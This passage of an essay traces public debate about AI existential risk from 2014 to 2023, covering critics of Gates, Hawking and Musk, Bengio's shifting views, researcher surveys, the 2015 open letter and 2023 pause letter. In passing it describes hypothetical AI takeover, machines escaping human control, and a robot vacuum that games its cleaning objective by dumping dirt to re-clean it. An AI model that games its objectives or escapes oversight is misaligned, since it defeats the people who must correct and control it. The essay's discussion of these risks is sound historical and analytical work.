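The journalist Erik Sofge answered Gates within days in the Popular Science article *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015", wondered whether Gates, Hawking and Musk knew something he didn't, and published answers from four people: Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, a company Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI; Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio, who headed the machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal.

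Sofge said he had chosen the researchers for their research history and professional experience in machine learning and deep learning, not for opinions they had already published. He reasoned that people who speak of neural networks reaching human intelligence usually mean those methods, so specialists in them would know whether to panic. That is a fair way to choose experts on the technology, but Sofge had originally contacted them for a different article. They were answering general questions about superintelligence and Musk's remarks, not responding to Gates.

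Musk had presented Vicarious as one of his sources of inside information, so Sofge asked how much time and money the company spent on guarding against superintelligence. He concluded from Phoenix's reply that the subject was "simply not on their radar". This undermines Musk's statement that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. It does not show that the danger is imaginary, since Hawking and his co-authors had complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem. In a friendlier article, George (2016) wrote that media hype should not distract people from what human-level AI could do about climate change or disease, but he also said that Vicarious had contributed to an open letter and a research document on the work needed along the way.

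LeCun considered Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". He thought people who saw superintelligence as inevitable were confusing intelligence with autonomy. Some people had asked him what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards, and he remarked that most of them were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. But he said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought, precautionary measures and guidelines. He compared this with the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was widely used. He and Bengio agreed that there was plenty of time.

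One researcher told Sofge that they would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. In 2012, Bengio had similarly called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm. According to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he added, "But ask me again in 10 years." Sofge noticed the same caution in 2015, writing that Bengio's answer about nuclear weapons dealt with the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown".

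Sofge was less careful, concluding that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". Four people from two companies and a university cannot speak for a field, and at least one of the four wanted precautions. Two weeks earlier, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also in Popular Science, had conceded that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, though it put them "in the extreme minority".

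### Bengio as a witness against alarm

Bengio set out his views at greater length a year later, in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016) had a subheading that described people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines as "misunderstanding the state of computer science". Bengio himself mostly discussed how AI worked at the time. He said that some people were "grossly overestimating" its progress, and that nobody had found a magical recipe. He criticised journalists for liking stories about a breakthrough in somebody's garage, and companies for wanting to present themselves as the ones about to deliver AI.

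Will Knight asked Bengio about a machine that improves itself until people can no longer control it, an idea central to Hawking's warnings. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. He said a learning system improves slowly, through millions of examples and only in specialised ways, and does not rewrite its own program. The machines were so stupid, he said, that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. They also needed a lot of human help, such as people labelling huge numbers of road images for self-driving cars.

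Then Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI. "Absolutely," Bengio said. "We ought to be talking about these things." For the foreseeable future he worried less about computers taking over the world than about misuse of AI, such as bad military applications and advertising clever enough to manipulate people. He also expected many people to lose their jobs and wanted society to agree on a response.

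Readers who wanted to cite an authority against alarm tended to leave out the second half of Bengio's statement. V_V (2016) quoted both halves in the LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, and concluded that Bengio had joined LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading deep learning researcher, in doubting that AI would *imminently* cause human extinction. Bengio had denied that the danger was close but said little about whether it would ever come. One reader objected to grouping the three, because Ng thought it useless to look more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio approved of people thinking about long-term safety.

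Bengio had also given a way to test his scepticism. He said a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, and that AI was "still far from that". Seven years later, anyone with access to ChatGPT could try this test. He had based his reassurance on the machines' limits, so it was reasonable for him to withdraw it when the machines improved.

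Bengio changed his mind gradually. David Krueger, a doctoral student in his laboratory, replied to V_V's post that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue", as had LeCun and Ng. Several years later, Krueger added that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had helped to change people's views somewhat. Krueger's comments are second-hand. Bengio remained cautious about forecasts. In his piece *Superintelligence*, he responded to newspaper predictions from January 2022 that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029, writing that the best researchers could not seriously make such predictions. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, while LeCun still told the BBC that machines more intelligent than people could be decades away, according to TechSpot.

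### Objections to the speaker and objections to the claim

Critics in 2015 often combined two different objections. They said that Gates, Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers and that what the three men feared would not happen.

Ramez Naam, a writer who had worked at Microsoft, stated the first objection in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*: "None of them are AI researchers". He then quoted several people who were. But he disclosed that he used to brief Gates regularly on progress in search technology, which suggests that Gates was better informed than most outsiders. Naam also made an argument of his own, though he admitted that he was not an AI researcher either. He evidently thought that an outsider could make a sound argument about AI, and if so, readers should judge the warners' arguments on their merits too.

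Other critics applied the standard just as unevenly. In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, published in *Fortune*, Sherman (2015) presented five people who argued against alarm, including an economist and a professor of ethics. Three years later, *Scientific American*'s *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* complained about famous people who make misinformed pronouncements on existential threats. It was criticizing Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and described Musk, Gates and Hawking, by comparison, as "scientists and technologists".

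The second objection was that a more intelligent computer would not necessarily have a will of its own or become sentient. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a clever computer will create its own goals and have its own will. He considered intelligence and free will entirely different things. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said computers were becoming more intelligent, but most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. He worried instead about trading programs that might crash the economy and power grids that might overreact to fluctuations.

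This is a good answer to *The Terminator* but a poor one to Bostrom, whose paperclip machine never acquires a will of its own. Luke Muehlhauser had made this point for the World Economic Forum a month before Etzioni's objection reached Naam's readers. Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. He agreed that machines would probably not wake up or be malicious, but feared that one might wipe out humanity as a side effect of doing its assigned task.

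Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist whom Popular Science presented as a calming voice, accepted a small-scale version of this problem. He said that people often give AI systems fairly general goals, so it was reasonable to study how to stop them from achieving those goals in some dramatically unexpected way. Etzioni's remaining objection is that autonomy is a choice, and that people could build very intelligent machines without letting them act alone. Naam made a commercial version of this argument, saying that nobody would buy a self-driving car that had opinions and might ask for a raise. But a customer who doesn't want a car with feelings may still want one that plans and acts without supervision, which is all that Muehlhauser's argument requires.

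The other version of the researchers' answer was that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), gives in its title one reason why laypeople might misjudge the distance. A person who can describe a photograph can usually also answer questions about it and guess what happens next. In 2015, a program that could label the same photograph could often do nothing else, so its performance was a poor guide to its general ability. Brooks also warned that "think" and "intelligence" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings.

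Selman doubted that a machine would rapidly make itself superintelligent. The difficulty of many problems grows exponentially with their size, so extra computing power does not produce an equal gain in ability. He thought researchers with 20 or 30 years' experience understood this better than newcomers did. He expected machines to match people at some skills, such as recognising speech, within 10 or 20 years, but found it much less clear that they would become great programmers or mathematicians. Stuart Russell responded to such confident statements by pointing out that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms.

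If the same warning came from Bengio instead of Gates, the objection to the speaker would disappear. The change of speaker would not logically affect Etzioni's point about autonomy or the claim that human-level AI is far off, though progress in AI could weaken the second. Most people could not estimate how far off human-level AI was, and they believed it was distant because researchers such as Bengio told them so. When Bengio changed his mind and joined those giving warnings, their critics lost an expert on whom the public had relied.

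The researchers' interests also complicate their testimony. LeCun worked for Facebook, Ng for Baidu and Horvitz for Microsoft, and all three companies were investing in AI. In 2013 LeCun had written that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", referring to the collapses in funding that followed inflated promises. That history gives AI researchers reason to play down both hopeful and fearful talk of superintelligence. Goldman's warning about a bias shared by a whole field therefore applies to the sceptics of 2015 as much as to the scientists who warned in 2023.

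### The Luddite Award

A third complaint was about the effects of the warnings. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours faster innovation, announced the candidates for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) listed ten, including campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that had banned red light cameras, and "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) has a fuller description of the alarmists, which names Musk, Hawking and Gates.

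The alarmists won ITIF's award in January 2016, with 27% of a month-long public vote. ITIF (2016) named the winner as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries", but the press preferred individual winners. Bolton (2016) put Musk and Hawking in the headline, *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, and Gates dropped out of the story. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, had said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI.

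Atkinson complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten policymakers and the public, and so reduce support for research that would raise productivity and wages. He did not say that the warners lacked expertise, so his complaint could apply equally, and perhaps more strongly, to a warning from a Turing Award winner, whom policymakers would find harder to ignore. But it assumes that the danger is small. If the danger is real, frightening policymakers may be useful. Zuckerberg made much the same complaint about irresponsibility in 2017. The vote does not show what researchers believed, because anyone could take part. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, dismissed the whole exercise as "dumb".

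### Scott Alexander's list

The blogger Scott Alexander was tired of articles that quoted only LeCun and Ng. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, he wrote that critics had once told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" shared his concerns. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, the critics began asking for real experts in the field, so he made a list of experts who shared his concerns.

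Alexander included only prestigious researchers in AI and machine learning, either professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists at large companies. Each had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, an extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. He found ten living researchers and added Turing and Good. Russell, the first on the list, had written that a mismatch between machines' values and people's could lead to "species-ending problems" if the machines were more capable than humans. David McAllester, an AI researcher in Chicago, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and called this "incredibly dangerous". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and the risks to become practically important after that. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in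 reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, said that future AIs "will not be under our control".

The list shows that some AI researchers were worried, but it is weaker evidence of a common fear. Alexander also accepted people who merely expected a singularity, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, wanted scientists and the public to discuss the subject but said little about whether the outcome would be good or bad. Hinton is not among the ten, and LeCun and Bengio appear in the post only on the sceptical side. Alexander also chose people for their opinions, so the list cannot show how common those opinions were. He thanked staff of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help and suggestions, and both organisations wanted the issue to get more attention.

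One reader doubted that even a long list would mean much. He said that an unreasonable number of astrophysicists seem to believe in microbes on Mars, presumably because people who find the idea plausible are more likely to enter the field. The same could be true of AI researchers and superintelligence. Another reader said that Hawking and Musk, unlike the researchers, had joined a very public movement. Russell's experience suggests that some researchers were holding back. He wrote that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue seriously.

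Alexander thought the two sides hardly disagreed. In his account, the sceptics said that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be foolish, but that a few bright people should probably look into the problem. The believers said the same with a different emphasis. He quoted LeCun's call for precautions and Horvitz's remarks to NPR as proof, and asked, "With enemies like these, who needs friends?" Krakovna (2015) summarised his post in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* for the Future of Life Institute, which she had helped to found, and was encouraged to find so little controversy.

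That understates the disagreement, since Alexander conceded that researchers differed seriously over how quickly to act. People can deal with problems as they arise if AI improves gradually, but they must solve them in advance if a machine can go from human level to far beyond it before anyone reacts. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the AI company Numenta, said in Sherman's article that people "can easily change direction should new existential threats appear", while Hawking and Musk feared that they could not.

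### What the surveys of AI scientists found

Unlike Sofge's interviews or Alexander's list, a survey can show how common an opinion is. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted the best-known one of the period. On average, as Slate Star Codex reported, the researchers who replied gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. They gave superintelligence about a 75% chance of following within another thirty years. These dates are much earlier than a reader of Sofge's article would expect, and they fit Gates's "few decades" rather well.

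The most-cited scientists in the survey also estimated the probability of five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. Muehlhauser reported the results for the World Economic Forum. On average, the scientists gave 40% to an "on balance good" outcome, the highest of the five, and "just 8%" to existential catastrophe. Those who shared Horvitz's view could cite the 8% as evidence that leading AI scientists thought catastrophe unlikely. Those who were worried could reply that a chance of about one in twelve is high for an outcome that severe. A few very worried scientists among many unworried ones could have produced the same average.

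Researchers who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply, though Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this. Bostrom was also not a neutral pollster, since he had just published a book on the danger. A later survey of machine learning researchers, described by the University of Otago, gave a somewhat later estimate, a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years. Muehlhauser warned against trusting such dates at all. He wrote that AI scientists are experts at building AI systems, "not experts at long-term forecasting", and that their record of predicting progress in their own field was mixed at best. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the scientists did, but they wanted to begin safety work early because they thought it might take several decades.

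## The 2015 open letter, signed by researchers and reported as Hawking's and Musk's

Several of the researchers whom journalists contrasted with Gates, including Horvitz, LeCun and Bengio, also signed an open letter about AI safety that came out the same month. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, released it on 11 January 2015. Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the volunteer-run institute in 2014.

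### A closed conference in Puerto Rico

The letter came out of a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The organisers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, to encourage frank discussion, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Popular Science reported that about 70 researchers attended and that the organisers at first would not release a full list of attendees.

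Nine of the eleven members of the scientific committee worked in AI, including Russell, Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Speakers discussed unemployment, the law on self-driving cars and when human-level AI might arrive. Musk spoke in one session, on whether an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Good had described, was science or fiction. Selman, who doubted it would happen, spoke in the same session.

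Musk still appeared in the first line of *Wired*'s article on the conference, which a blog reposted as CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015). The reporter thought it remarkable that someone so famous had spoken at a conference on AI ethics, a subject long left to "obscure academics".

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. It said that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. Researchers had mostly worked on making AI more capable, and the letter called for more work on making it dependable and good for society. It said AI systems "must do what we want them to do." The only dangers it mentioned were unspecified "potential pitfalls".

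Hawking had talked about the end of the human race and Musk about summoning a demon, but the letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its signatories did not ask for regulation. All four scientists who wrote the May 2014 article in *The Independent* signed it, according to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), which called the letter "rather modest". The letter leaves out the article's warnings, but one passage repeats its hopes for AI in almost the same words, except that it mentions ending disease and poverty but not war.

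The details were in an attached research agenda, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). It begins with near-term problems such as unemployment, legal liability, privacy and autonomous weapons. In the technical part, Russell and colleagues distinguish building a system correctly from building the right system. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A mathematical proof that the robot follows its instructions would not help, because the instructions are wrong. The instructions for Bostrom's paperclip machine are wrong in the same way, but that machine is far more powerful.

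Later in the agenda, Russell and colleagues discuss AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They say that few researchers would confidently call the chance of this negligible, and recall that in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". They argue that the probability need not be high to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They also wanted research on how to verify a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself, the kind of machine Hawking feared. Such a machine would have to establish that its successor was safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the most obvious way to prove this.

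The insurance argument let people with very different fears sign the same letter. It also limits what the letter supports, since a small chance of disaster may justify funding research without justifying a halt to development.

### Leading AI researchers among the signatories

Russell is first on the list of names, followed by Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. The list also includes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who later co-founded OpenAI. Musk is thirty-seventh and Hawking forty-sixth.

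*AI Magazine* printed the letter and the earliest signatures that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The magazine's editor wrote that the names were in the order people had signed, but that seems unlikely, because the AI researchers come first, then a group of business people, then academics from other fields. On the day the letter was published, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) named Hawking, Musk and several Google employees, but not LeCun, Hinton or Bengio. Reporters could not have named those three if they signed after the first news reports, as they may have, but could have named Russell, Norvig or Hassabis.

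CSER counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories that day, and by the winter nearly 7,000 people had signed. Many of the later signatories were artists, film-makers and others with no connection to AI, so the total is a poor measure of opinion among researchers.

People could sign the letter without expecting a catastrophe. Etzioni signed, and so did the founders of Vicarious. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI and an early signatory, described the letter as a response to Hawking's and Musk's concerns. But Walsh (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, also wrote that AI able to threaten society's future was probably some way off. He noted that for the last 30 or 40 years, researchers had been predicting it was another 30 or 40 years away. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria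 in the press, and called an AI takeover "not that big of a worry for us".

By Goldman's reasoning, these signatures are weak evidence for existential risk, because a researcher who thought extinction very unlikely would have signed almost as readily as one who feared it. The letter does show that scientists were publicly involved before 2023, since Hinton and Bengio signed its call for AI safety research eight years earlier, but they did not say then that AI might end humanity.

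### Headlines and opening lines

The institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), credited "top AI researchers from industry and academia". Musk also wrote on Twitter that the world's top AI developers had signed. The headline from the news agency AFP, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), matched the letter fairly well. Other headlines were more dramatic, such as BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* and Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* (2015). Statt (2015) began an article for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, with a "sociopathic supercomputer", though he said it was decades away. Two other outlets named the celebrities in their headlines, The Register in *Hawking and friends* (2015) and Latin Post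 in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015).

| Report | Signatories mentioned first | How it described the letter |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* | Hawking, Tallinn and Musk | A call for a renewed focus on safety and ethics |
| BBC News | Hawking and Musk, as "scientists" | A pledge to make AI research benefit mankind |
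| Live Science | Hawking and Musk | A warning of potential dangers |
| Statt | DeepMind's co-founders, MIT professors, IBM and Microsoft experts | A pledge to keep AI under human control |
| The Register | Hawking, Musk and Wilczek | A call for greater caution |
| Latin Post | Musk and Hawking | A call for safety measures, "issued" by the two men |

AFP, the BBC and The Register did not name any AI researchers. Live Science named Norvig and the founders of Vicarious, but only near the end of its article. The BBC and Live Science also repeated Hawking's 2014 remark about the end of the human race, a claim the letter did not make. The Register repeated it too, but called the letter "considerably more upbeat" than Hawking's or Musk's warnings.

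Popular Science called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and complained that reporters kept quoting the same two people, neither of them an AI researcher. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told the magazine that the letter was meant to show that AI researchers were responsible, and she was alarmed that the coverage had focused on superintelligence.

The reporters were wrong about what the signatories had asked for, but they had some reason to bring up superintelligence. The institute existed to reduce threats to humanity's survival, and the research agenda had a section on very advanced AI. A few days later, Popular Science admitted in an added note that it had "underplayed" the institute's interest in the subject.

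Even Cecilia Tilli, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who had signed the letter, put the famous names first. Her article for *Slate* (Tilli, 2015) began by describing how she had joined Hawking, Musk, the astronomer Martin Rees and "other artificial intelligence researchers", wording that counted all three men as AI researchers. In July, when the Future of Life Institute released a letter against autonomous weapons, WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the January letter as having had the support of Musk and Hawking.

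### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces the announcement, in which Musk defers to the scientists: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was giving the money for that reason. Their agreement can hardly have been his only reason, since he had been warning about AI since the previous June. In a video about the gift, he said one could imagine outcomes from which civilisation would not recover. The press preferred to emphasise the danger, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

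The institute announced the first grants in July. It had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. One project, at MIRI, studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but most had little to do with a robot uprising. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people. Dietterich wanted them to notice situations their designers had not foreseen. Three teams worked on machines that learn what people want by watching what they do.

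Musk supplied about $6 million of this money. The rest came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had recently made AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first to seek mainstream academic work on the subject. Tegmark told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2015), that all earlier investment had gone into making AI systems more intelligent.

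Open Philanthropy reported that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn from the grant competition, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that the application was too much work for too little money, because the institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The money therefore supported less safety research on deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, than it might have.

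The grants also gave some signatories a financial interest in the subject. Russell, Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, who headed the main international AI conference, had called for more research and then received money to do it. The funders also had ties to some applicants. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had helped to create Open Philanthropy, disclosed in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that its staff included friends, former colleagues and a former director of groups that had applied.

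Musk's name also dominated the news of the grants. Fortune (2015) opened its report with Hawking, Gates and Musk. The University of Oxford headlined its notice about a £1 million award *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, had complained about the January coverage, but the institute itself called the programme "Elon-Musk-backed" in its press release and mentioned the fears of Gates, Musk and Hawking in the second paragraph, before describing any of the projects.

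### Whether the fame helped

Some researchers welcomed the attention. Dietterich told Oregon State University that for a long time only a few small academic circles had discussed the risks of AI, and that the "long-overdue attention" and the money were a very important step. But he did not share Musk's fears. He expected the real dangers to come from software errors and cyberattacks, and considered machines that try to exterminate people more science fiction than scientific fact.

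Others disliked what the subject was now associated with. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom reported that Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" and that the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier said the argument was really about religion. When Musk repeated his warning to the US governors in 2017, Etzioni said in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* that Musk's "obsession" with existential threats was "a distraction". This was an early example of the criticism that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

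There is stronger evidence that fame helped than that it did damage. Musk's money paid for most of the grants, and Open Philanthropy thought that some of the projects, but probably not most, would have found funding elsewhere. Researchers distrusted the celebrities' claims, but Etzioni's objection that intelligence is not autonomy would apply whoever was speaking, and he signed a letter that Musk had also signed. There is also no evidence that the applicants who withdrew did so because of Musk. Researchers such as Dietterich could take his money and still reject his view of the danger, so the gift could build up safety research without making the extinction claim more respectable.

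In January 2017 the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. Hassabis, LeCun and Bengio signed them, but headlines again featured Hawking and Musk. The principles went further than the 2015 letter. One called for efforts to plan for and reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI, in proportion to their expected impact. Bengio had endorsed this principle six years before he became known for warning about existential risk.

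## The pause letter of March 2023, with Musk and Bengio on one list

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the principles from the Asilomar conference six years earlier, but its demand was much more drastic. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March. The letter is dated 22 March, and the institute published it on 29 March.

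The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every major developer. If the companies would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would oversee, so that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested limiting the amount of computation used to train a system.

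The letter gives its reasons as four questions. Two are about machines spreading propaganda and taking people's jobs. The other two are whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear, but permanent loss of control is part of the usual definition of existential risk. Unlike the 2015 letter, the 2023 letter included the claim that AI could pose this risk, alongside concerns about propaganda and jobs shared by many people who don't believe that claim.

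The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. EMSNow's reprint, *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, lists Bengio first, followed by Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Selman, who had said in 2015 that an AI takeover was not much of a worry, also signed. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. Of the three celebrities best known for warning about AI in 2014 and 2015, only Musk signed, since Hawking had died in 2018 and Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

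More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter came out. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, although two MIT students who studied the signatories put the number above 50,000 that May. Unverified names may explain the difference. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early list included forged signatures of LeCun and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. The institute said someone had shared the letter on social media before it was ready and pranksters had added names. It then began checking the names.

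### Musk in the headlines, Bengio at the top of the list

Reporters may have missed Bengio's signature in 2015, but in 2023 his name came first and most of them still led with Musk. Perrigo's headline in *Time*, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), named nobody else. The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023) also named Wozniak, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but not Bengio or Russell. BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* quoted Russell at some length but left out Bengio.

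The New Daily's *Musk, experts urge pause to AI systems* (2023) named both scientists and called them "AI heavyweights", but only after Musk, Wozniak and the head of Stability AI. Trade papers were a little more likely to put researchers near the front. Carrier Management placed Russell second, between Musk and Wozniak. The Canadian site IT Business began with Bengio, who works in Montreal, and put Musk fourth. Bengio's own institute, Mila, published *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). As in 2014, institutions and local outlets promoted their own people, while most of the general press chose the most famous name.

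The letter was the first big AI warning after the release of ChatGPT. It received enormous attention while its public face was still Musk, a celebrity who had been saying similar things for nearly nine years. The new AI systems are a better explanation for that attention than the shift from celebrities to scientists in the headlines, which had not happened yet.

The scientists' names may still have helped. The Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) paired Musk with "prominent computer scientists" in its headline and opening line, so a reader who recognised only Musk would have learned that specialists agreed with him. An editor might also have taken the letter more seriously than another warning from Musk alone, though nobody tested either possibility at the time.

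### Musk's signature and his foundation's money

Critics of Musk's signature mostly questioned his sincerity. NHPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023) quotes a professor of digital and information law who called it "deeply hypocritical" because Tesla had fought hard against accountability for defective AI in its cars. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda when misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter since he bought it. She also had a personal grievance, because Twitter's planned charges for data threatened her research.

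Others suspected a commercial motive. Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018, and the letter called for nobody to train a system more powerful than OpenAI's newest model. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark, the institute's president, called the idea that Musk wanted to slow down the competition "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. When asked whether a pause would help other countries, the institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

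Musk's later conduct gave critics more reason to question his motives. He announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that after xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, Musk invited researchers to join it, and LeCun, who worked for its competitor Meta, pointed out that this was inconsistent with signing the pause letter. Founding xAI is consistent with having wanted OpenAI to pause so that he could catch up, but it also fits the view he stated in 2017 that it was better to build superhuman AI than to leave it to others.

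Musk's funding of the institute tied him to the letter more closely than his signature did. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave it €3,531,696 in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The BBC noted that the institute named Musk as an external adviser, and Kelly (2023) called it "a nonprofit backed by Musk" in *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*. Reuters at first described his foundation as the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor".

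Tegmark's denial does not fully answer the complaint, because a donor can affect which letters an organisation writes without drafting any of them. But the institute had been concerned with existential risk since before Musk's first gift in January 2015, and there is no sign that he had to persuade anyone there. His money is a reason to discount the institute's enthusiasm, and perhaps to question Russell's, since Russell had received one of the grants Musk helped fund in 2015. It gives no reason to think that Bengio, the most qualified signatory, was insincere. Critics who concentrated on Musk because he was the most prominent signatory did not answer Bengio's warning.

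### Why people signed

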